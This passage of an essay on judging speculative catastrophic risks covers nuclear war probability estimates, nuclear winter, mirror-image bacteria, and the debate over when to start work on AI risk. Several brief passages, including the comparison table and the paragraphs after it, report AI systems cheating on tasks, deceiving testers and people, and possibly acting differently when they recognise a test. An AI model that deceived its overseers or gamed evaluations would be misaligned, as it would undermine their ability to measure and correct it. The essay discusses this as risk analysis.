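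Military planners have also left some known effects out of their models. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the area of broken windows was nearly 16 times the area of serious structural damage. Cold War planners rarely considered injuries from glass militarily important, so nobody modelled them well. A follow-up volume, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found that the US Defense Department's models still concentrate on immediate effects that matter to military operations and leave out the political, economic and social consequences.

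### Eighty-one years without use in war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. After 81 years without such use, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 83 chance, or about 1.2%, that it will happen in the next year.

We can estimate an upper bound on the hazard from the 81 years without nuclear use. At a constant hazard of 3.6% a year, the chance of going that long without use is only about 5%, so higher hazards fit the record badly. (A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7%.) The record is much less useful for telling a low hazard from a very low one.

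| Constant hazard per year | Chance of 81 years without use |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are weak evidence about the annual hazard, because such a period is only about twice as likely with a hazard of 0.1% as with a hazard of 1%. Someone who initially thought these two hazards equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

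The result also depends on which event we count. If we include 1945, there has been one year with nuclear use out of 82, and the version of Laplace's rule that allows for past events gives a 2.4% chance of nuclear use in the next year. But only one country had the bomb in 1945, so that year may be weak evidence about war between nuclear powers. The engineer Martin Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads. Starting there leaves 71 years without nuclear use, and the rule gives 1.4%.

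These calculations assume a constant annual hazard, but the actual hazard changes from year to year. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, and relations between nuclear-armed countries have changed several times. Hellman uses a constant rate for simplicity but acknowledges that the risk has varied a great deal.

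Suppose the chance of nuclear weapons being used in war was 20% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.2% in each of the other 80 years. These numbers are invented, but they fit the record well because they give a 68% chance of no use over all 81 years. A future year like 1962 would then be a hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary one, and we can't predict which kind of year comes next by counting the quiet ones.

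Our survival is also difficult to use as evidence. If a full-scale nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to examine the record would find no such war in it, however high the hazard had been. Some philosophers conclude that the record is therefore no evidence about the hazard of such wars. Others reply that humanity was more likely to survive if the hazard was low, so our survival is still evidence for a low hazard. This dispute matters much less for smaller wars. If a nuclear weapon had destroyed one city in 1970, historians would have lived to record it, so the absence of such an attack is ordinary evidence.

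### What near misses add

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, which began a 13-day crisis with the Soviet Union that could have led to nuclear war. American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered an immediate nuclear response before deciding against it.

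Lesser false alarms were common. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives American figures for 1977 to 1983. Operators held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to examine possible signs of attack from one type of sensor. In three of the seven years, two alarms reached the next level, which normally required confirmation from a second type of sensor. The causes of false alarms have included weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time.

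*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. All of them ended without one, which is some evidence that the safeguards work, so the number of close calls doesn't by itself show that the hazard is high. If the incidents were spread over the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, they happened about 0.82 times a year. Since none of the 60 led to war, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 62 chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives an annual chance of nuclear war of about 1.3%. Applying the rule to 73 years without nuclear war, and ignoring the near misses, gives the same figure.

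A longer list of incidents raises the estimate of how often they happen and lowers the estimate of how dangerous each one is. These effects nearly cancel, so finding another 60 incidents in the archives would barely change the estimated risk of war. To learn more from near misses, an analyst needs separate evidence of how close each one came to war, such as what the people involved were about to do. Assessing that closeness is largely a matter of judgement, and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Barrett and colleagues note that the American early-warning command has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

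### A fault-tree model

Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system, such as a nuclear power station, is to fail. They start with the failure and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for one kind of nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because its leaders wrongly believe they are under attack.

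In the main branch of the tree, a false alarm has to look serious, officials have to pass it to the country's leaders as a probable attack, and the leaders have to decide to launch before anyone discovers the mistake. Barrett and colleagues modelled calm periods and crises separately, because an attack seems more plausible in a crisis and officials accept weaker evidence of one. They took one crisis like that of 1962 in 50 years as the most likely rate, but allowed for anything from none to about three in that time. They also gave most of the other inputs ranges, and ran the model 10,000 times.

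The mean estimate was a 2% chance of such a war each year, and the median was 0.9%. The 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%, so the upper bound was 350 times the lower. The median fell to 0.3% under the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis.

The range is so wide partly because the most important steps have almost never been tested. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket, that had led a national leader to consider an immediate launch, and that leader did not launch. After one trial and no launches, Laplace's rule would give a one in three chance of a launch the next time, but few people would trust a number based on so little evidence. Barrett and colleagues used a similar method for the steps that had never failed.

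Barrett and colleagues also compared their result with the 37 years since 1975 without a war of this kind, assuming that the warning systems had worked in much the same way throughout. But that record is evidence only against models with a best estimate above 8% a year. Their false-alarm data were about thirty years old, and they assumed that Russia's systems worked much like America's. They thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but that the model might also leave out many ways the systems could fail.

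The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the assumed number of crises, for instance, would affect both figures, so the estimated cut of about two-thirds may be more reliable than either figure.

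### Asking nuclear experts

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of its kind, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Participants spent a median of nine hours on two surveys in 2024 and explained their answers in writing.

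The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%. The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The more worried participants pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. The less worried ones stressed that deterrence had lasted since 1945 and that killing ten million people would probably require attacks on several major cities.

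Participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave China a 25% chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would more than double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and that a deliberate nuclear explosion, other than a test, would quadruple it. If a weapon exploded by accident, the median participant would not change the estimate, and about 15% would lower it, because the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer. So even people who study the subject disagree about whether a serious near miss should make us more worried or less.

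Other groups have produced different figures. In 2005, 79 security experts surveyed for the American senator Richard Lugar gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design inflated the estimates. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%.

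| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 quiet years | Any use of a nuclear weapon in war | 1.2% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch because of a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35%, for 2022 |
| Experts in Williams and colleagues | More than ten million deaths | 0.24% |
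| Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% |

A single nuclear explosion is more likely than a war that kills ten million people, which partly explains why estimates for the war are lower. But people also disagree about the same event. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated their chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

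The National Academies' 2023 report helps explain why such disagreements persist. Its committee reviewed nine methods of analysis, including game theory and models like that of Barrett and colleagues, and concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Expert opinion is often the only source. The committee identified seven types of routes to war, such as deliberate escalation, unauthorised launch and misinformation. A fault tree of false alarms covers only one of them. The committee considered risk analysis more useful for narrower questions, such as how much a particular safeguard would help, than for estimating the overall probability of war.

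For the 2024 volume, the National Academies gathered information in classified meetings over seven months and found that the US government had made few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which analysts update daily to judge whether deterrence might fail. The tool is qualitative and excludes accidental launches and launches prompted by false alarms. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* had considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

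### From nuclear war to nuclear winter

Ten million deaths would be an enormous catastrophe but would amount to only about 0.1% of humanity. Most arguments that nuclear war could threaten everyone depend on its effect on the climate. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the air, it could block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail far from the fighting. Scientists in the early 1980s named this effect nuclear winter. Later studies predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme early estimates but still found that a superpower war would cool the whole planet catastrophically.

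Research on the climate effects of nuclear war revived in 2007. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* reports that the newer climate models show abrupt cooling in both hemispheres, starting within weeks and peaking two to three years after the war. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that some of this work found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, even with today's smaller arsenals. A war between India and Pakistan would cause less cooling, but one study found that it could still substantially reduce China's rice production for a decade.

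Scientists largely agree on what would happen if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. University researchers have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have argued that it is unlikely. Ross suggests that institutional interests explain much of this split, since severe climate effects would weaken the case for being able to strike first. The laboratories' interests are a good reason to check their work, but they are not evidence that the predicted soot would rise high enough. Ross also says that the university scientists set out to warn the public about nuclear war, so their motives can be questioned too.

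The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, traces the whole sequence from explosions to fires, soot, climate, crops and society. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, far more than now exist. The committee ran no simulations of its own, and Congress had not asked it to consider radioactive fallout.

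The committee thought scientists understood the climate relatively well. It found much larger gaps at the start of the sequence, because nobody knows which targets a country would attack, how much of a modern city would burn or how much soot the fires would produce. Past city fires may be a poor guide, since building materials and fire safety have changed. It also found large gaps at the end of the sequence, where the outcome depends on how ecosystems, farmers, traders and governments respond.

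These uncertainties build up along the sequence. For example, if four quantities were multiplied together and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 81 in either direction, although independent errors would usually partly cancel. The National Academies concluded that nobody can yet give precise environmental or social outcomes for any particular nuclear war, and recommended that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

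### From nuclear winter to extinction

Even a severe nuclear winter might not cause extinction. To do so, the cooling would have to destroy food production almost everywhere for longer than stored food could last, and every group of survivors would have to fail to find other food. All the targets in the National Academies' scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere. Many people in the Southern Hemisphere would therefore survive the explosions, but they would face the cooling and the loss of trade. No observed event comes close to showing whether everyone would starve.

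Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament give a rough idea of how likely a nuclear catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The median nuclear specialist gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Both groups' estimates for extinction were far lower. Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates suggests that a catastrophe of that size would lead to extinction about 7% of the time by the specialists' figures and about 2% by the superforecasters'. Ratios of medians are crude, but both groups clearly expected survivors in the great majority of cases.

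There is even less evidence about a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Historians can study societies that collapsed and later recovered, but none of those collapses was global. So although nuclear war is a demonstrated threat to cities and countries, its threat to humanity's survival is speculative.

### Comparing the evidence link by link

| | Nuclear war | Uncontrolled AI | Mirror-image bacteria |
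|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the cause | About 12,187 warheads | AI is in wide use, but nobody has shown that a system could take permanent control | None exist |
| Known mechanism | Blast and heat are well understood, but scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere | Researchers have described possible routes and tested parts of them | Biologists infer it from experiments with mirror-image molecules |
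| Observed harm | Two destroyed cities | Smaller harms, but no permanent loss of control | None |
| Precursors | Crises and false alarms | Systems that have cheated on tasks or deceived their testers | Some mirror-image parts, made by chemists |
| Frequency data | 81 years without use in war | None for the feared event | None |
| Evidence for extinction | Climate and crop models, with no direct test | Arguments and expert judgement | Biological arguments, with no direct test |

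The evidence on nuclear war is clearly better in the first five rows, although its advantage in the frequency row is smaller than it looks. The gap is much narrower in the last row. Climate models are more developed than any model of how AI might cause extinction, but they only predict temperatures and can't show whether the last survivors would find food.

One objection to this comparison is that the evidence differs only in degree, and that the difference is shrinking. Researchers can now measure many of the abilities a dangerous system would need, and they have recorded AI systems misleading people in tests. If this continues, the evidence on nuclear war and the evidence on AI might differ much less in a few years.

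The objection is largely right, but more evidence about precursors might not settle how large the risk is. Nuclear analysts have dozens of documented near misses, and their estimates of the annual risk still differ by large factors. Similarly, a test in which an AI system deceives people shows that one step towards a catastrophe can happen, but not how often the remaining steps would follow.

AI researchers can put the same AI system through thousands of simulated situations and count how often it misbehaves, whereas nuclear analysts cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis. But those counts may not reflect how the system behaves in real use, because it may act differently when it recognises a test. They also go out of date much faster than figures on missiles and radar, since developers may replace the system within months. And if AI that could take control does arrive, researchers will at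 first have no record of years without a takeover from which to estimate the risk.

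## If the threat may be decades away, why not wait?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should usually wait until a new problem takes a concrete form before putting much effort into it, and he has argued this about AI for well over a decade. His argument applies to early work on any speculative threat, even one that is real and would do enormous harm.

### The case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have worked hard and achieved nothing, because they knew so little about the world in which those problems would arise. Hanson accepts that AI will one day deserve much effort, but he thinks most of it should come later, when people will know more and have more to spend, since money saved and invested now will grow.

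Before building a nuclear plant, engineers use its design to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst, a particular strut broke, or both at once. Hanson doubts that anyone can do the same with an abstract description of a future system. Most technologies also fail in small ways first. Cars crash often and each crash kills few people, so engineers can learn from real crashes.

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) applies this to losing control of AI. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already deal with managers and generals who stop obeying them, and Hanson thinks their methods mostly work. He expects competition between many AI systems to limit the harm any one can do.

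That requires many systems with similar abilities, which Hanson expects because innovation mostly consists of small improvements. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. Smooth progress also makes the timing more predictable. If AI depended on a single breakthrough and the average wait was 200 years, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in any year, including next year. Hanson agrees that this would justify early work. If AI depended on many small steps, the wait might be 180 to 220 years, and nobody would need to worry about next year. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

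Hanson also worries that premature warnings may lead people to ignore later ones. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that the time for space colonisation has come, so people may not listen when it does. He would like between ten and a hundred people to think about the dangers of AI, partly so that they can tell everyone else when to start.

Toby Ord takes the risk from AI far more seriously than Hanson does, but he reached a similar conclusion about some kinds of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he describes people as nearsighted about time, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to make out its form, its likelihood and the best ways of reducing it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may then learn that another kind matters more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought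 specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

That figure is a guess, and it leaves out the growth of savings. Ord notes that ordinary investments might double in two or three decades. If both figures are right, money saved now for later research will do more than twenty times as much good as the same money spent on research now.

### Work that is worth more early

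Ord thought some kinds of work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early rather than later. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction prevents more wasted effort if it happens early. A researcher who trains early can use the skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too quickly may collapse or lose sight of its values.

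Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If each step depends on the one before, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year can't replace ten years of work. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Hanson replies that building up a research field makes sense only if it will be ready about when people need it. Otherwise the new experts will spend their careers waiting. So he and Ord disagree about how far away AI is, as well as about the value of preparing.

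*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply from 2019, argues that some important decisions cannot wait. If one line of research leads towards AI that nobody can control, people are much more likely to abandon it while success is decades away than after someone has put working code online. The reply also questions Hanson's assumption that people can fix a problem once they see it. If dangerous AI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, gradual progress could give people a decade of warning through worsening accidents and still leave them without a remedy in time.

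The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out a more general argument about irreversible decisions in 1974. Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley to build a dam. There is a 50% chance that the dam will bring a net gain of $20 million, and a 50% chance that the valley contains something valuable, in which case flooding it will bring a net loss of $10 million. Flooding the valley today is worth $5 million on average. But if a survey next year will show what the valley contains, the government can wait and build only if the survey finds nothing valuable. Waiting is worth $10 million on average, less the cost of a year's delay. Economists call the extra $5 million the option value of waiting.

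The argument for waiting is a reason to delay whatever people cannot undo. With a speculative threat, that is usually the technology rather than the precautions. Scientists who put off making mirror-image bacteria can still make them later, but they may be unable to reverse the decision to make them once the bacteria have spread. The argument also gives some reason to delay precautions, because nobody can get back years of research on the wrong problem. But people can recover from a wasted research budget, and governments can lift an unnecessary ban.

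When mistakes are reversible, waiting and adjusting often works well. RAND's *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996) compared two fixed climate policies, one that did little and one that stabilised emissions, with an adaptive policy that responded to new information. The fixed policies worked well if the estimates behind them were right but could fail badly if they were wrong. The adaptive policy avoided large errors by changing course, which only works if the damage comes slowly enough for people to respond.

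### When does early work win?

Suppose a group has a fixed amount of effort to use either now or later. Early work would remove a fraction e1 of the expected harm. Later work would remove a larger fraction, e2, but there is a chance q that the threat arrives before the later work is ready, and then it removes nothing. On average, later work removes (1 − q) × e2 of the harm, so early work is better when:

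*e1 > (1 − q) × e2*

| Early work as a share of later work (e1 ÷ e2) | Early work wins if q is above |
|---|---|
| One twentieth | 95% |
| One tenth | 90% |
| One half | 50% |
| Four fifths | 20% |

If specific research is worth a tenth as much now as it would be later, it should wait unless the threat is more than 90% likely to arrive before the later work is ready. If another kind of work is four fifths as useful now as later, starting now is justified when that likelihood is more than 20%.

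The size of the harm does not appear in the condition because it is the same on both sides. An enormous harm is a good reason to work on a threat, but doesn't by itself show that the work should happen now.

The size of the harm matters again if people can afford to work both now and later. Early work then adds protection in cases where later work comes too late, which removes q × e1 of the harm on average. If q is 10% and e1 is 1%, early work removes a thousandth of the harm, and that may be worth a lot of money if the harm is human extinction. This assumes that paying for early work does not reduce what people do later.

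The condition also covers Ord's exceptions. Training researchers may remove no harm directly, but it can increase e2 or reduce q. Suppose, for illustration, that later work would remove 40% of the harm but has a 50% chance of being too late, so it removes 20% on average. Direct research now, with a tenth of the effect of later work that arrives in time, would remove 4%. If the same effort went into training people who could finish the later work sooner, and this cut the chance of being late to 30%, the average would rise to 28%. Training would then add 8 percentage points, twice as much as direct research.

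The value of q depends on when later work begins. If people wait for a warning, q is the chance that the warning time is shorter than the lead time. Fission was discovered about six and a half years before the first atomic bomb. If work on a defence had begun on the day of the discovery, it could have been ready in time with a lead time of five years, but not ten.

If people instead plan to start on a particular date, q comes from the timeline distribution. The invented technology in the first section's table has a 36% chance of arriving within ten years and a 56% chance of arriving within twenty. If a defence takes ten years to prepare and people plan to start in ten years, q is 56%. But work that starts today also has a 36% chance of being too late. Early work is therefore better only if 0.64 × e1 is greater than 0.44 × e2, which means it has to be more than 69% as effective as later work.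 The simpler condition gives a threshold of 44% because it assumes that early work is always ready in time.

### Would anyone recognise the warning?

Anyone who plans to wait needs a way to know when to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for years Hanson's main opponent on AI, doubts that people will ever agree that the time has come. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time.

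Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects plenty of warning signs from AI, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

One reason not to wait is that people can explain any milestone away, and sometimes they are right to. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that computers could play chess without much general intelligence. Another reason is that most people are not at the front of the field, so they judge how near a technology is by how hard the work seems to them. It can seem just as hard two years before success as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901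 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

Yudkowsky chose examples in which people were surprised, and the history of the atomic bomb supports only part of his argument. Physicists recognised fission as a warning within weeks, so a sign can be clear to specialists long before the technology arrives. But the American government took more than two years to act on it in earnest. The AI forecasts of November 2026 support his argument better, because forecasters who had seen the same measurements still disagreed by more than a decade.

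Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would dismiss it just because thirty years is a long time. Anyone who wanted to wait would have to explain what work is needed, when each part should start, and why none of it should start today. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to delay work on AI have rarely made such a schedule, and that without one they are just procrastinating.

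Hanson suggested that experts keep watch by listing the problems that stand between current AI and human abilities, and reporting which ones AI can now handle. He had also studied ratings of how automated about 800 categories of American jobs were, and thought that continuing to track them might reveal a change. But as he acknowledged, that measure shows what AI is already doing to the economy. It could therefore change less than one lead time before a sudden danger, which would be too late for a useful warning.

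People should also choose the sign in advance, because anyone who waits to choose until it appears can decide that it doesn't count. Someone who decided in 2024 to start preparing when AI first solved a famous open problem in mathematics would have had to start in 2026, decades before AI researchers typically expected such a solution. They could still have argued that the problem was easier than it looked, but that would have contradicted their own earlier judgement.

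A warning sign chosen in advance can still be a bad one, so it makes sense to tie small, reversible steps, such as drafting a law, to early and doubtful signs, and to save larger steps for stronger ones. Tying steps to signs also reduces the risk of crying wolf, because someone who says "if this happens, we should do that" has not claimed that disaster is close. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that people leave buildings when they hear an alarm partly because they have practised it since childhood. Governments could rehearse their responses to warning signs too.

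### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about mirror-image bacteria, though they expected that nobody would be able to make them for at least a decade. Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria themselves.

*Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides that members of the group presented in April 2025, estimates that mirror life is 15 to 30 years away by default. With a programme costing $500 million to $1 billion, which the slides compare to the Human Genome Project, the estimate is more than 10 years. As with the atomic bomb, the date depends partly on how much people are willing to spend.

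Progress has shown signs of speeding up since then. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not fully alive, and it is made of ordinary molecules rather than mirror-image ones. But a working synthetic cell is half of the most likely route to a mirror bacterium, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI more powerful than any then available could shorten the rest considerably. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* still put mirror life at least a decade away, the same minimum that Adamala and colleagues had given fifteen months earlier.

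Waiting is hardest to justify if it means waiting until someone has made the first mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but that nobody could spread such defences through whole ecosystems. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve out of this dependence, or someone might deliberately remove it. This means e2 is small in the condition, so prevention is the better choice even if q is low. RAND's *Mirror Life* describes the usual approach as watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear. Hanson recommends something similar, but the RAND researchers conclude that it would not work here.

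A better way to wait would be to ban mirror bacteria in, say, 2032. Scientists would know more by then about which steps are dangerous, and if the estimates are right, nobody would have made one yet. The main objection is that laws and treaties take a long time, which is why Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting on them now. They also expect few reliable warning signs before the first successful experiment, which might be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

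A technology is also easier to give up before anyone depends on it. No industry relies on mirror bacteria yet, though that could change by 2032. The two scientists who wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 knew of nobody still working towards mirror bacteria, but Kalra and colleagues mention laboratories that have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

The response has been fairly quick. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists have also met in several countries to discuss the subject, including at the workshop that led to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The UN board called for international red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee for a worldwide moratorium.

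In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies then had another 180 days to write detailed rules. There is no binding global ban, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all research of this kind, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. It also generally allows research done entirely on computers.

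Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. Both thresholds are fixed in advance and would be reached before the dangerous organism existed. An earlier threshold would leave a larger safety margin but could block useful medicine. More than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, which treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients.

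The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether, by the end of 2030, major private research funders will restrict mirror biology or require oversight of it, and whether American, European or British agencies will bring it under their dual-use research rules. These questions measure how quickly institutions are responding. A warning system would also need questions about scientific milestones, such as when someone will first build a living bacterium entirely from non-living parts. RAND is working to identify such milestones.

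The danger from mirror bacteria is still an extrapolation, and scientists can't fully test it without making the organism they fear. If the warning is wrong, though, the world will have lost little by heeding it, because mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits that mirror molecules or other methods can't provide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. So mirror bacteria are an unusually easy case for early restraint, and a much weaker guide to technologies that people badly want, such as AI.

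Early action also carries a risk, because warning about a threat can encourage others to pursue it as a weapon. Szilard feared the atomic bomb, but his early efforts helped start a race to build it. Kalra and colleagues think some governments or groups might see mirror life as a weapon they could control, and they advise the United States to avoid statements that could start a competition.

### Hanson's advice and AI since 2022

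In 2022 Hanson wrote that the leading machine learning systems had fairly similar abilities and were improving gradually, and that "none seem remotely inclined to mount a coup". AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, and people can interpret the events of those years as evidence for or against his advice.

The first objection to it is his forecast of at least a century. By November 2026, even Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in March 2026 that widely used AI systems had already shown evidence of deception. If only a hundred people had worked on AI safety until such problems appeared, the field would now be trying to train its first large group of researchers, perhaps with only a few years left.

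Hanson's job ratings might not have given warning either. Benjamin Todd judged in 2026 that AI had so far had little effect on employment, even though AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that same year. Hanson's list of unsolved problems would probably have worked better if experts had kept it up to date.

Hanson advised working on problems once they became concrete. The case for this advice is that AI has developed much as he described. Several companies sell systems with similar abilities, and no single system has suddenly overpowered the rest. Problems such as deception have appeared in small and visible forms before doing catastrophic harm. Researchers can now study them in real systems, whereas someone working on AI safety in 2010 could not test ideas on the language models that later came to dominate the field. Many of the problems are now concrete, so someone who followed his advice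 would be working on them today with much better tools.

Hanson's rule is easier to defend than his forecast, but in practice the rule relied on the forecast. People who thought human-level AI was a century away had no reason to train researchers in 2019. They would have put the chance of needing those researchers within ten or twenty years close to zero, which now looks far too low. Nobody can yet say how much harm the mistake would have done, because that depends on how useful the early work turns out to have been and on whether making AI safe takes longer than making it dangerous.

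Ord's advice has held up better, partly because it included a schedule. In 2014 he recommended spending a decade mostly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, and for AI both his schedule and Hanson's rule now favour direct work on existing systems.

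## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

People who start work on a speculative threat have to choose which arrival date to prepare for. If AI that could escape human control is three years away, most of the people who will make the decisions already hold their jobs, and only quick projects will help. If it is thirty years away, training students and building institutions may do more good.

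The value of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that date turns out to be correct. The most likely date is therefore not always the one most worth preparing for. An early date can have high leverage even if it is unlikely, because few people will have had time to prepare for it. If the technology takes thirty years, researchers who are now children can help, whereas only people who start now can help if it takes three.

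### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this reasoning into a formula for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as making fusion power economical. Giving every child a laptop is not such a problem, because people can estimate its cost fairly well.

Suppose a problem will take somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, and nobody knows which power of ten is right. The chance that it takes 10 to 100 years of work is then one third, and so are the chances for 100 to 1,000 and for 1,000 to 10,000. A total of 100 researcher-years gives a one in three chance of success, and 1,000 gives two in three. Every doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points, wherever it starts. If the difficulty lies between a and b, the general formula is:

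*chance of success after x units of work = ln(x ÷ a) / ln(b ÷ a)*

The slope of this curve gives the value of one more unit:

*extra chance of success = 1 / (x × ln(b ÷ a))*

An extra unit of work is therefore worth a constant divided by x, where x is all the work the problem will receive before people need the solution, including future work by others. In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points if x is 100, and a tenth of that if x is 1,000.

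The assumption of equal chances for each power of ten is rough. In the essay where he derived the formula, Cotton-Barratt argued that anyone this uncertain must spread their beliefs smoothly over several powers of ten, so that the assumption is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range. But it can be badly wrong at the ends. If making AI safe requires at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, and AI arrives after people have done 300, one more researcher-year achieves nothing. This is a serious weakness in the case for early work, because the formula gives extra work the highest value when the least work has been done.

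### Early against late

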